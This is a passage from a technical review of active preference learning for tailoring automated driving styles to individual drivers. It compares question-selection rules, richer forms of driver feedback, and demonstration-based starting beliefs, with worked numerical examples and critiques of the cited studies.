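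| Speed, comfort | Volume removed | Program's uncertainty | Driver's average uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| (3, −2) | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| (6, −6) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Volume removal gives the same score to a useless pair, whose two options are identical, and to the most useful pair, whose options differ greatly. It ranks both above a pair worth 0.31 bits. Information gain ranks the identical pair last and favours the pair with large differences, because brisk and gentle drivers would rarely answer that one wrongly.

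In simulations with 100 random reward functions, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, both in driving and in three other tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

Fifteen people then tried both rules in the driving and ball-tossing simulations, and 12 did so with a real robot arm. They first ranked the features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently. For each task they answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each one. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and ball tossing, those questions also included fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of these two tasks, they watched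 the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

So 15 questions per rule were enough for people to see a difference in the result. The study shows that information gain works better than volume removal with real people, but it didn't compare either rule with choosing questions at random.

The same work includes a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a cost, c(Q), and the program stops when no remaining question has an information gain greater than its cost. If every question has a cost of 0.25 bits, the program would ask the (3, −2) question in the table but not the (2, −2) one. The cost can also vary by question. One version gives a pair a lower cost when its two options differ mainly in one feature, since such a pair is probably easier to interpret.

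This is a sensible way to limit the burden on drivers, but someone has to express a driver's time and patience in bits. Bıyık and colleagues chose the number of bits using 100 simulated users whose true weights they knew, so that questioning stopped at about the point where learning levelled off. A carmaker doesn't know its drivers' true weights, and nobody has measured how many bits a minute of a driver's time is worth.

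### Ten questions at a time

Choosing a good question also takes time. In the driving simulation, choosing questions one at a time took 79 seconds each because the program had to repeat the random walk after every answer, then search over starting positions and control inputs for the best pair. A driver who answered 70 questions would spend an hour and a half waiting.

Bıyık and Sadigh reduced this to about 5.5 seconds by choosing ten queries at once. Their program generates 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and calculates the feature differences once. For each batch, it scores all the pairs and keeps the best 200. It can't just use the top ten because they tend to be nearly identical, such as ten versions of the same lane change.

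Their best remedy was successive elimination. The program finds the two queries among the 200 with the most similar feature differences and discards the one with the lower score. It repeats this until ten are left. The remaining queries are both informative and varied, and the elimination adds almost no time to the 5.4 seconds per query needed to take the top ten directly.

The comparison with 79 seconds isn't quite fair, as Biyik and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 extension of this work. The slow program built its queries from scratch, while the batch program picked them from a prepared set. But the prepared set probably explains only a small part of the gain, which comes mostly from spreading the work of sampling and scoring over ten queries. That work took nearly all of the roughly 54 seconds needed for a batch of ten, and the program would need about as long to pick a single query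 from the same set.

Batches reduce the waiting but not the number of questions, because the program can't use an answer until it chooses the next batch. In a test on an artificial system where every combination of features was possible, choosing one question at a time needed the fewest questions, successive elimination needed more, and random choice needed the most. The theoretical guarantee is also ten times weaker for batches of ten, because the proof assumes that only one question in each batch removes any volume.

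Biyik and colleagues later found a better way of balancing information and variety, called a determinantal point process. In its simplest form, the score for two queries with information gains q₁ and q₂ and similarity s is

q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

A pair of queries worth 0.30 bits each, with a similarity of 0.9, has a score of 0.0015. If the program swaps one of them for a query worth 0.25 bits and the similarity drops to 0.1, the score rises to 0.0056. In simulations with 60 queries, this method beat the other batch methods in driving and in three of four robot tasks. It took about 3 seconds to choose each driving query, compared with 36 seconds when queries were chosen one at a time.

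Whether batches are worth the extra questions depends on where the driver answers. A driver answering at a screen would notice a 36-second wait after every answer. On a test loop where the next suitable bend is 45 seconds away, the computer could finish choosing the next question before the car got there, so batches would add questions without saving any time.

### Ignoring differences that don't change the driving

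Information gain scores a question higher for reducing any uncertainty about the weights, even uncertainty that has no effect on what the car does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this wastes questions.

Suppose the car can merge in front of another car or behind it, and the driver's weight on speed is 1. The weight on closeness is equally likely to be −0.3, −0.6 or −3. The car should merge in front if it is −0.3 and behind otherwise. The program can ask a question that separates −0.3 from the other two weights, or one that separates −3. If the driver never makes mistakes, both questions have an information gain of 0.92 bits, but only the question about −0.3 is certain to settle which manoeuvre the driver wants.

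Ellis and colleagues score a query by how similar the remaining possible drivers will be after the answer:

Σ E[P(answer, given w) × P(answer, given w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer, given w)]

The sum runs over the possible answers, and w and w′ are two weight vectors drawn independently from the belief. The function f measures how alike two drivers are in whatever way matters to the designer. In the merging example, f can be 1 if both drivers want the same manoeuvre and 0 otherwise. Before any question, the expected similarity is 0.56. The question about −3 raises it to 0.67, and the question about −0.3 raises it to 1.

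The designer could also choose an f that compares how two reward functions rank a set of trajectories, or how well each predicts the answers of a driver who has the other. The trajectories should come from the place where the car will drive, even if the driver answers the questions somewhere else. This would suit a driver who compares clips on a screen and then rides on real roads.

The method learned better than information gain in all three areas the researchers tested, but none involved driving. One used artificial data with 15 features. In another, the program asked about a robot arm feeding a patient and then applied the answers to a different model of arm. In the third, it learned what makes a good comment from a veterinary forum and applied that to a philosophy forum. Computers generated all the answers. The choice of f is also risky in a car, because a designer who tests similarity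 only on motorways will get a program that doesn't ask about pedestrians.

Ellis and colleagues, including Bıyık, also report that information gain has no known theoretical guarantee, although the 2019 paper had offered one similar to the one for volume removal. Their own method has a guarantee only if f produces diminishing returns, and they note that the usual scores don't produce them.

### Asking during the drive

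A program can go further and ask only when the answer would change what the car does next. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, tested this on a simulated crowded highway. The driver compares two possible actions, such as slowing down and moving one lane to the right, instead of two finished trajectories. In one example, the car has caught up with a slower car and can't move left. An aggressive driver might want to overtake on the right, while a calmer one would rather slow down, so the program asks.

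The value of a question is the expected score of the best action after the answer, minus the score of the best action now. Suppose the program gives equal probability to closeness weights of −0.3 and −1 in the merging example. Merging in front then has an average score of 0.48 and merging behind 0.57, so without asking, the car merges behind. If a reliable answer revealed the weight, the car could do what the driver wants in either case, for an average of 0.63. The question is therefore worth 0.06. On an empty road, both drivers would want the same thing and the question would be worth nothing. The car asks only if the value exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. (The formula printed in the paper picks the best action separately for each possible driver, which would make every question worth zero.)

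Before the first drive, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the value of each action for many kinds of driver, who differ in their preferences for lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. So the questions only have to identify which kind of driver is in the car.

In an online study, 22 people each took five simulated drives with this method and five with each of two alternatives. One alternative asked a question whenever it was unsure how good its best action was, and the other asked at random moments.

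| When the car asked | Questions | Immediate repeats | Gap from preferred speed | Agreement that it drove well (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer was valuable | 8.24 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.36 |
| When it was uncertain | 10.33 | 8.51 | 14.7% | 4.73 |
| At random | 8.81 | 1.03 | 11.3% | 4.32 |

The totals are similar because Myers and colleagues had tuned the methods in simulation to ask about equally often. The more useful result is that the car came closer to people's preferred speed with about the same number of questions. The uncertainty-based method was fairly easy to beat, though, since more than four-fifths of its questions repeated the one just before. People rated the driving significantly higher than with random questions, but not significantly higher than with the uncertainty-based method. If the counts are for a single drive, each person answered about 41 questions over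 the five drives.

The method assumes that the driver answers instantly. At 25 metres per second, a speed participants could choose, a car travels 75 metres in the three seconds a driver might take to decide. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead to give people more time. Even then, the car would tend to ask when traffic is most demanding, which is a bad time to distract a driver who still has to supervise it.

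### Keeping the questions realistic

Neither volume removal nor information gain depends on whether a trajectory looks like normal driving. Questions are informative when the two trajectories differ greatly, and random control inputs produce many strange trajectories. The program may therefore ask the driver to compare a car that crashes repeatedly with one that reverses off the road. Participants had to judge collisions in Bıyık and Sadigh's study and reversing cars in the study by Katz and colleagues.

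Biyik and colleagues point out that a program can learn the true weights from poor trajectories alone, if the trajectories cover a wide range of feature values. That is correct if the driver's preferences are a weighted sum of the features. But a driver who has to choose between two crashes may pick the one that looks less deadly, and the program will treat that choice as evidence about how fast to drive in ordinary traffic.

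The simplest remedy is to limit what the program can vary. The rule that Bıyık and Sadigh took from the 2017 work also let the program choose the other car's movements, but they fixed these to make the trajectories more realistic. A designer can go further and prepare the whole trajectory pool in advance, as Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues did with recordings by professional racing drivers.

Another remedy is to show only trajectories that some plausible driver would consider best. Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier rule of this kind, maximum regret. The program finds the two plausible sets of weights for which mistaking one for the other would be worst for the driver, then shows the best trajectory under each. The driver compares two sensible manoeuvres, and the answer affects an important decision. The drawback is that the planner has to find the best trajectory for every set of weights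 under consideration.

Realistic trajectories differ less from each other, so a driver's choice between them gives less information. In the three-driver example, if realistic driving allowed a difference of only two units on each feature instead of six, the information gained from one answer would fall from 0.62 bits to 0.23.

### Newer methods from outside driving

Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, also compare the best options for different plausible weights, but their program designs the surroundings as well. It draws several varied weight vectors from its belief distribution, works out the best route for each and finds the most informative pair of routes. It repeats this in imagined environments, for instance with gravel in place of grass, and asks about the most informative pair overall.

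They tested the method on a delivery robot crossing a grid of different terrains and on routes through a street map, not on traffic. With ten simulated users, it settled on accurate weights within 15 questions, while a method that picked from random routes by information gain took about 25. Both parts of the method seem necessary. On new terrain, the routes chosen with the full method scored on average 0.7% below the ideal. Without the designed environments, they scored 4.5% below, about the same as with the random-route method.

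The program in the 2017 driving method could already choose the starting positions as well as the other car's movements, so to a limited extent it was designing traffic scenes. A program could place a lorry in the next lane of a simulator to find out whether the driver minds, but in a real car it would have to wait for a lorry to appear.

The largest apparent saving comes from *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026). In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The paper's program learns from comparisons what the controller should aim for. It scores each possible pair of trajectories by multiplying its uncertainty about the answer by a measure of variety, which includes the distance between the two trajectories. Without that distance, near-identical pairs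 would score highly because their answers are always uncertain, as happens with volume removal.

The program started with 20 answered pairs and chose 20 more from a pool of 280. Its controller did about as well as one trained on all 300 pairs, and better than one trained on 20 random picks from the pool. But the task was to steady three masses joined by springs, and a formula supplied the preferences by picking whichever trajectory settled sooner. After each new answer, the researchers trained two versions of the controller and kept the one that settled faster in tests. They note that with a real person, choosing between the versions would take another comparison each time, raising the total from 40 to about 60. They don't report how many random pairs would have been enough, and it may have been far fewer than 280.

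Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compare ways of choosing queries more directly in a simulation of robots that assist human movement. To reduce its error on held-out comparisons to 10%, their program needed 958 queries chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a new rule. The new rule picks the query that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty across a set of close calls. At two minutes per comparison, it would save a person about 18 hours over random queries but still require almost 14.

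These totals are high partly because the test was strict and the reward function depended on eight outcomes in a curved way. When the researchers left out the closest test pairs, the new rule needed only about 50 queries. With the largest number of outcomes they tried, information gain needed more queries than random choice. Park and Collins suspect that it concentrated on regions where the program's guesses disagreed only because it had little data. No people took part in the simulation, so it doesn't show whether the same thing would happen with a real driver and a long list of features.

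### How much selection can save

When researchers counted the questions needed to reach a fixed standard, selecting the questions typically cut the number by about half. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues reduced it from about 25 to 10, and Park and Collins from 958 to 413. All these counts come from simulated users. In the human studies of information gain and of asking during the drive, researchers compared the quality of the result instead and found modest gains.

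Selecting questions should help most towards the end of questioning. Suppose a driver with four weights never makes a mistake, and random pairs differ evenly in every direction. Before the first answer, the program can't predict the driver's answer to any pair. Once the remaining weight vectors all have an alignment of at least 0.95 with the true one, it can predict the answers to 61% of random pairs, so asking about those pairs would add no information. At an alignment of 0.99, the figure is 82%. Park and Collins likewise found the largest relative savings on close calls.

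Each answer still gives at most one bit of information, however good the rule for choosing questions. Easier questions can lower the minimum number needed by reducing mistakes, but with four features and an alignment of 0.95, even a driver who made no mistakes would have to answer eight. To need fewer, the program has to get more than one bit from each answer or start with fewer possible drivers to tell apart.

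## Fuller answers and better starting points

A driver comparing two lane changes can often say why one was better. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* describes a program that also collects this reason. After each comparison, the driver picks the feature most responsible for the preference from a list of seven, which includes speed, distance to other cars and keeping to the right-hand lane.

A driver can answer a comparison in two ways, or in 14 if the answer includes a reason. Adding a reason therefore raises the most information one answer can convey from 1 bit to log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits. Finding seven weights to an alignment of 0.95 takes 12.7 bits, so the theoretical minimum number of queries falls from 13 to four for a driver who never makes mistakes.

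### Asking why

The program learns from the reason through a second choice model:

P(driver names feature f) = exp(β′ |w_f ψ_f|) / Σ exp(β′ |w_i ψ_i|)

Here ψ_f is the difference between the two trajectories on feature f, and w_f is that feature's weight. Their product is the feature's contribution to the lead in score, so the driver is most likely to name the feature that made the biggest difference. The sum runs over all the features, and β′ is a separate noise coefficient for reasons. (The formula printed in the paper has no absolute value around the weight, so drivers would hardly ever name a feature they strongly disliked. A later formula in the paper includes it.)

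A reason helps most when the comparison is too easy. Suppose trajectory A is two units better than B on both speed and comfort. Brisk, balanced and gentle drivers all prefer A by the same amount, so if the driver chooses A, the program learns about the driver's type only from the reason. With β′ = 1, a brisk driver names speed 83% of the time, a balanced driver 50% and a gentle driver 17%. If the driver names speed, the probability that the driver is brisk rises from 0.33 to 0.55.

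In other queries the reason adds no information. If A is faster and B is more comfortable, comfort is the only reason to pick B. But the program treats the choice and the reason as independent evidence, so it counts the same fact twice and raises the probability of the gentle type to 0.71 instead of 0.55. The researchers accepted this so that the program could still use the reason when a driver picked the wrong trajectory. They mention an alternative that would avoid the double counting by considering only the features that favour the chosen trajectory.

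In simulations with 20 reward functions and up to 40 queries, the program learned faster when the simulated drivers gave reasons, whether or not they made mistakes. Letting drivers say "I don't know" when no feature stood out helped further. For one simulated driver, the probability the program gave to weights close to the true ones rose from about 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the researchers also included "I don't know" answers in the program's model of the driver, that probability fell to 0.23. They suspect the change interfered with volume removal, the rule the program used to choose its questions.

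To make the simulated mistakes realistic, the researchers ran a small pilot with real people and estimated the noise coefficient of their comparisons, where a higher value means less noise. It was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when the program also asked for reasons. These values imply that if one trajectory scores 0.5 higher than the other, people would pick it 69% of the time in plain comparisons and 94% of the time when also asked for reasons. Giving reasons may not have caused this improvement. When the program was going to ask for a reason, it preferred pairs that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare.

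In the main study, ten students with at least a year's driving experience answered 20 plain queries and 20 with reasons. They then saw ten new traffic scenes, each with two trajectories, one the best under each set of learned weights. They chose the trajectory based on the weights learned with reasons 74% of the time.

The participants' ratings suggest that drivers won't find these questions hard, even though a person can dislike a ride without knowing which measurement was responsible. On seven-point scales, they gave the questions 5.8 for usefulness and 6.3 for making the comparisons easier. But the participants were university students, the researchers describe them all as comfortable with such questions, and they could skip any they weren't sure about. Even if the questions are easy to answer, people may be mistaken about why they liked a ride, just as many students in the 2017 driving-style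 study failed to recognise which car drove most like them.

The study gave both methods the same number of queries, but 20 queries with reasons require up to 40 answers. The researchers didn't test whether 40 plain comparisons would have worked as well. That matters on a screen, where a new comparison takes perhaps 20 seconds. In a moving car, another comparison takes minutes and a reason takes a few seconds, so a second question about the same two rides is worth asking even if it teaches less.

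The features also need names that a driver understands, which rules out most features learned by a neural network. A driver who hates being close to lorries can't say so if the list has no entry for that. But if this driver keeps answering "I don't know" whenever a lorry is nearby, the designer has a clue that the list is incomplete, which plain comparisons wouldn't provide.

### Asking how much

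Wilde and colleagues ask how much better one trajectory was. The driver moves a slider between a strong preference for A at +1 and a strong preference for B at −1, with no preference in the middle. A driver who made no mistakes would put it at

s = (R(A) − R(B)) / (αδ)

or at the nearer end if the result falls outside the range. δ is the largest difference in score, for this driver, between any two available trajectories. α describes how the driver uses the slider. With α = 1, the driver moves it all the way only for the largest possible difference, and with α = 0.25, for any difference at least a quarter as large. The program estimates α together with the weights. To allow for mistakes, it assumes that the driver adds a random error of typical size σ and then rounds to the nearest notch.

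In the merging example, suppose three drivers all give speed a weight of 1 but give closeness weights of −0.6, −1 and −3. All three would rather merge behind the other car, so their plain choices would be the same. Suppose also that the best available trajectory has a speed of 1 and a closeness of 0, and the worst has a speed of 0 and a closeness of 1. With α = 1, the drivers would put the slider at 0.04, 0.15 and 0.38 towards merging behind, respectively.

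A plain choice between two trajectories only rules out the weights that favour the one the driver rejected. A perfectly accurate slider position that is not at either end gives an equation the weights must satisfy. With ten features, ten such equations would normally be enough to find the weights exactly, apart from their overall scale.

The researchers tested the method on the driving simulation with ten features, using 71 simulated preferences, four values of α and σ = 0.1. The program chose its queries by information gain. In the comparison condition, drivers could also answer "About Equal".

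| Queries | Alignment with choices | Alignment with slider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Ten slider answers did slightly better than 20 choices. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.77 and 0.86 after 20 queries.) The difference in driving was much smaller. After 20 queries, the best trajectory under the weights learned from choices earned 98% of the maximum score, compared with almost 100% for the slider. The slider's advantage in alignment also shrank when the researchers returned to the four standard features.

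Real people were much less accurate with the slider. In a pilot with three people, σ = 0.35 fitted the answers best. A standard bound from information theory limits a slider answer to about 2.5 bits at σ = 0.1 and about 1.25 bits at σ = 0.35. The latter is barely more than the one-bit limit for a perfect choice, though drivers make mistakes with plain choices too.

Thirty-two people then used sliders and choices to teach a robot arm how to serve a drink, answering ten queries for each method. The slider answers gave significantly better predictions of people's later answers than the choices did. But people did not rate the final movement significantly higher with the slider, perhaps because ten queries were enough for a simple task. They found choices easier (4.5 against 3.8 out of 5 in one experiment and 4.6 against 3.6 in the other) and did not find the slider more expressive.

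Nobody in these experiments was judging how a car drives, and the slider has an additional problem in that setting. The formula assumes that the driver already knows how large the differences between rides can get. A new driver doesn't know this after two rides, and may push the slider to the end for a difference that would seem minor ten rides later. The program would then misread the early answers, unless it first showed the driver a very gentle ride and a very brisk one.

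### Pointing at a style

*PECAN*, by Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, lets people choose a driving style directly by clicking on a square map. A neural network learns the map from demonstrations of two situations, following a car on a motorway and crossing an intersection. Somebody labels the most extreme demonstrations, such as the fast ones that stay close to other cars, and the network learns to put those with the same label in the same place, whichever situation they come from. In practice, this leaves the extremes in the corners and the milder styles between them, so one click sets the style for both situations.

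Ten people used the map to make a simulated car match a target speed and distance from other cars. They needed 6.1 clicks on average, compared with 7.2 queries when they taught the car by comparisons, but the difference wasn't significant. The comparison program had an advantage because the researchers had given it speed and distance as features, while the map came from 24 demonstrations. Most participants preferred the map because it was quick, but some would rather watch two cars and choose one.

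The researchers assigned each person a target, so the study measured how quickly people could reach a style they had in mind. Many drivers don't have one in mind but know what they like when they feel it, which is the main argument for comparisons. A map also becomes hard to use with more than two or three dimensions. But it narrows the search before the driver answers any questions, because it contains mainly styles between those other people have demonstrated.

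### One demonstration first

Most drivers can also demonstrate a style themselves. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to find roughly the right weights and comparisons to refine them. They reason that a demonstration contains more information than a comparison but is less accurate. The starting belief is

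P(w) ∝ exp(β_D w·Φ(ξ_D))

where ξ_D is the demonstration and β_D says how well the program expects the person to demonstrate. Suppose the driver demonstrates a lane change that scores 2 on comfort and 0 on speed. With β_D = 1, the brisk, balanced and gentle types start at 0.12, 0.27 and 0.61 instead of a third each. With several demonstrations, the program adds up their features before taking the exponential. Three like this one would raise the gentle type to 0.91.

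In simulated driving, a program that started from one demonstration needed 10 queries to reach the alignment it reached in 30 without one. This is one of the largest savings in the literature, but a planner produced the demonstration from the simulated driver's true weights, so it showed exactly how that driver wanted the car to drive.

More demonstrations didn't always help. In a simulated task with a robot arm, starting from three was worse than starting from one, though still better than starting from none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the demonstrations, since the arm is harder to control than the simulated car. Three poor demonstrations make the program more confident in the wrong weights than one does.

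They also tried adding a third option to each query, starting with the demonstration. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the favourite becomes the third option in the next query. At least one option is therefore always reasonable, and a ranking of three has six possible answers, so it can provide up to 2.6 bits of information. In a car, this would require no more rides than comparing two new trajectories, provided the driver remembered the third.

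The ranking helped most when the initial demonstration was poor. With the worst of 100 simulated driving demonstrations, the program with the third option learned as much from ten queries as the ordinary version did from well over 25. With the best demonstration, the ordinary version needed about 20.

Fifteen people tested the basic method on a real robot arm. They preferred the result of one demonstration and 15 queries to that of five demonstrations alone. Several of them had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, which made their demonstrations poor. Drivers can control a car much better than that, so demonstrations alone would probably have done better in a car. The study also didn't test comparisons alone, so it doesn't show whether the demonstration reduced the number of questions people had to answer.

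### A virtual passenger

Other people's driving can also provide a starting point. Theiner and colleagues used it to speed up preferential Bayesian optimisation of their planner's settings, which are its five weights. After each comparison of two laps, a Gaussian process estimates the score g of every combination of settings, with an uncertainty for each, and the program picks the next pair to maximise

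E[max(g(a), g(b))]

The value of a pair is the expected score of whichever combination turns out better. Suppose combinations P and Q are both certain to score 0.6, while R is equally likely to score 0 or 1. The pair P and Q has a value of 0.6. The pair P and R has a value of 0.8, because the better score is 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The program therefore tries R, which could score much higher, alongside P, which is certain to score reasonably well.

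With five levels for each setting, three settings have 125 combinations and five settings have 3,125. An answer about one combination gives little information about very different ones, which helps explain why the researchers found it impractical to tune more than three settings. Their four-step remedy was to have a virtual passenger answer first.

They began with 22 laps by experienced drivers, whom they had asked to drive either comfortably or quickly. They used these laps to build a statistical model of human driving, with a typical speed and a normal amount of variation for each point on the track. The variation is larger where the drivers differed more.

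The next step was the virtual passenger, a formula that scores any combination of settings. A computer simulates the planner's lap with those settings and calculates how probable that lap is under the model of human driving. The virtual passenger always prefers the more probable of two laps.

The researchers then scored all 3,125 combinations, which can form more than 4.8 million pairs. They gave the search only the 243 pairs with the largest differences in score. Such pairs show which settings are clearly bad but not which of the good ones are best, so the search could still end with settings the virtual passenger wouldn't have chosen.

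Finally, they gave the virtual answers less weight by setting the probit choice model's noise level, σ, much higher for the virtual passenger than for the real one. Suppose σ is 1 for the real passenger and 5 for the virtual one, and the program is comparing two possibilities, that A leads B by 2 or that B leads A by 2. A real answer in favour of A multiplies the odds of the first possibility over the second by about 12, and a virtual answer multiplies them by only 1.6, so one real answer outweighs five virtual answers to the same question.

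The search with the virtual passenger consistently beat the ordinary one across five runs of each. It also mostly avoided the uncomfortable laps that the ordinary search tried. A third method, which compared each new combination with the best so far, did about as well as the ordinary search with the same number of laps.

A simulated passenger gave all the answers in these runs. The researchers recorded five driving styles, built the virtual passenger from four of them and used the fifth as the passenger whose tastes the program had to learn. Both passengers judged laps on the same track by the same kind of formula. This is a favourable test, since a real passenger may care about things that no recording of human driving contains.

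### Scores from simulation, corrections from the passenger

In March 2026, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, improved on this by using the virtual passenger's actual scores. The 2025 method had turned the scores into comparisons, which discarded most of the information in them. The better of their two new models is

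g(θ) = g_sim(θ) + c(θ)

where θ is a combination of settings, g_sim is the score learned from simulation and c is a correction learned from the passenger's comparisons. If the simulation scores A at 5 and B at 3 but the passenger picks B, the correction has to raise B relative to A by more than 2, unless the passenger made a mistake. The correction is a Gaussian process too, so it also changes the estimates for similar settings.

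The program first tried 100 combinations in simulation, without a passenger. Ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation needed about 10 to 15 comparisons to match what the new models recommended before the first comparison. At two laps per comparison and 60 km/h, that would save a passenger 48 to 72 minutes. The 10 to 15 comparisons can't be compared with the 60 in the 2025 study, because that study measured the best lap tried so far, while this one measured the lap the program would recommend.

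The other model treats the simulation and the passenger as two related sources and estimates from the data how closely they agree. It was less consistent, probably because a few comparisons are not enough to estimate that agreement. The passenger was again simulated, with preferences based on recordings of a single driver.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A demonstration can show a driver's preferences about some features better than others. If a driver demonstrates on empty roads, the program can learn how fast they take bends but not how much room they leave beside lorries. It still has to assign a weight to that room, and the weight will depend on chance details of the recordings.

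In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the starting belief one feature at a time. An earlier method sorts the features into those the program learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned poorly and those that don't matter for the task. The program keeps its estimates for the well-learned features and replaces those for the poorly learned ones with an even belief. A language model judges which features are irrelevant, and the program sets their weights close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly learned features, so a program that selects questions by information gain asks mainly about them.

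The program also shows the person what is still uncertain and prompts them to focus on that when comparing. This reverses the approach in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, where the person tells the program which feature mattered.

In simulated tasks with a robot arm, starting from the corrected belief rather than the uncorrected demonstrations improved the score of the learned movements by an average of 13% after five queries and 11% after ten. When the demonstrations had missed only one feature, the explanations improved performance for the first few queries and then made it worse. People who focus on a single feature give the program no information about how to balance it against the others.

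Twelve people then tried the method on a simulated arm carrying a mug of coffee, with ten queries for each task. The corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the result, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. People found the questions easier with explanations but did not significantly prefer having them. One participant said they liked to balance the features themselves.

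Merker and colleagues told the participants what the robot should achieve, so the study measured how well the program recovered an assigned goal, not the participants' preferences. They also gave the program the correct list of poorly taught features. In the simulations, the program had to work out this list itself, and it sometimes misclassified a well-taught feature as poorly taught. It then discarded good information and started from a worse position.

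### A starting belief that doesn't fit the driver

Demonstrations are a particularly risky starting point for a car because many people don't want it to drive the way they do. Suppose a driver who takes bends briskly wants a gentle ride as a passenger. After several recordings of the driver, the program assigns probabilities of 0.90 to the brisk type, 0.09 to the balanced and 0.01 to the gentle. It then asks about the usual pair, in which A is two units faster and B is two units more comfortable, and the driver picks B every time.

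| Answers in favour of B | Brisk | Balanced | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

After five answers, the program gives the gentle type about the same probability as it would have after one answer if it had started with even odds. The recordings have therefore added four questions for this driver. For a driver who does want a brisk ride, the same recordings would remove about five. In this example, using the recordings reduces the average number of questions if they are right for about half of drivers or more. But the drivers who have to answer more questions are the ones who most need to be asked, since a car that copied how the other drivers drive would already have satisfied those drivers.

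None of these studies tested a real driver whose wishes differed from the starting belief. The closest evidence comes from the study by Palan and colleagues, where poor demonstrations slowed learning but still worked better than starting with none. Clumsiness is a different problem, though, because it varies from one attempt to the next. A driver who always drives briskly but always wants a gentle ride will give consistent recordings, and each new one will increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

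It is safer to rely on the starting belief only for what nearly all drivers share, such as the signs of the four standard weights, which already save four bits. Shifting it towards calmer driving would suit many people, since students in the 2017 study preferred a more defensive style than their own on average, but Schrum and colleagues found that more than a fifth of drivers preferred a bolder version. How fast to take a bend differs from person to person, so the program should start with a wide belief about bend speed, even if the driver's own recordings look clear. The large noise level that Theiner and colleagues gave the virtual passenger also keeps the belief wide.

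A confident starting belief can also keep the program from detecting its own mistake. In the example, the question about A and B has an expected information gain of 0.23 bits with an even start, but only 0.05 bits after the recordings, because the program already gives one answer a high probability. If it skipped every question expected to gain less than 0.1 bits, it would never ask this one. The driver would get a brisk car and no questions, and the session would look like a great success if judged by the number of questions asked. A designer can prevent this by having the program always ask a few questions that compare the driver's recorded style with a calmer one and a bolder one, even when its confidence is high.

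## A method that stopped after about eleven queries

Many drivers dislike how lane centring steers. *A Trajectory Planning Method for Different Drivers in the Curve Condition* (2021) attributes this partly to systems that follow the same trajectory for everybody, a problem most obvious in bends. In *Online Personalized Preference Learning Method Based on In-Formative Query*, Ran, Chen and colleagues let each driver search for a better trajectory by comparing rides through a bend. Their program also determined when to stop the comparisons, which was after an average of 11.1 in a test with 29 people. The researchers concluded that it had learned most people's preferences quickly and accurately.

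### Thirty ways through one bend

The whole study takes place on one empty bend, which the car enters and leaves at 40 km/h. Ran and colleagues planned ten paths, some closer to the inside of the lane and some closer to the outside. They combined each path with three speed profiles, whose lowest speeds in the bend are 20, 30 and 40 km/h. This gave a pool of 30 trajectories. The program describes each one by nine measurements in three groups:

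| Group | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Safety | Largest offset to the left of the lane centre; largest offset to the right; shortest time until the car would cross a lane marking |
| Comfort | Range of sideways positions; average jerk (how fast the acceleration changes); average yaw acceleration (how fast the car's rate of turning changes) |
| Efficiency | Lowest speed; highest acceleration; average of 1 divided by the time until the car would cross the right-hand marking |

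The reward function has two layers. In the lower layer, each group gets its own weighted sum, for example

U_safety = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃

where x₁ to x₃ are the three safety measurements. The upper layer combines the three results:

U = θ_S U_safety + θ_C U_comfort + θ_E U_efficiency

The layered formula is still a weighted sum of nine measurements, so it can't express any preference that an ordinary weighted sum couldn't. The layers let the program use more answers. After each pair of rides, the driver says which felt safer, which was more comfortable, which was more efficient and which they preferred overall. The first three answers each help to set the weights within their own category, and the overall preference sets the upper weights. The program starts with a wide bell curve for each upper weight, centred on one third.

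### Almost the same, and answers the model didn't expect

Drivers could also answer "almost same" to any of the four questions. The program treats this as two opposite answers to the same question:

P(almost same) = P(A preferred) × P(B preferred)

In the three-driver example, "almost same" therefore moves the belief just as far towards the balanced type as two contradictory answers did. The formula shifts the belief in a sensible direction, but it isn't a proper choice model, because the probabilities of the three answers add up to more than 1.

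The method's most unusual step comes after the Bayesian update, when the program checks whether its new estimate predicts the answer the driver has just given. If it doesn't, the program raises the noise coefficient β, which Ran and colleagues call the perception coefficient, and repeats the update. It continues until the prediction is right or β has risen by 3. β starts at 1, so a single answer can quadruple it.

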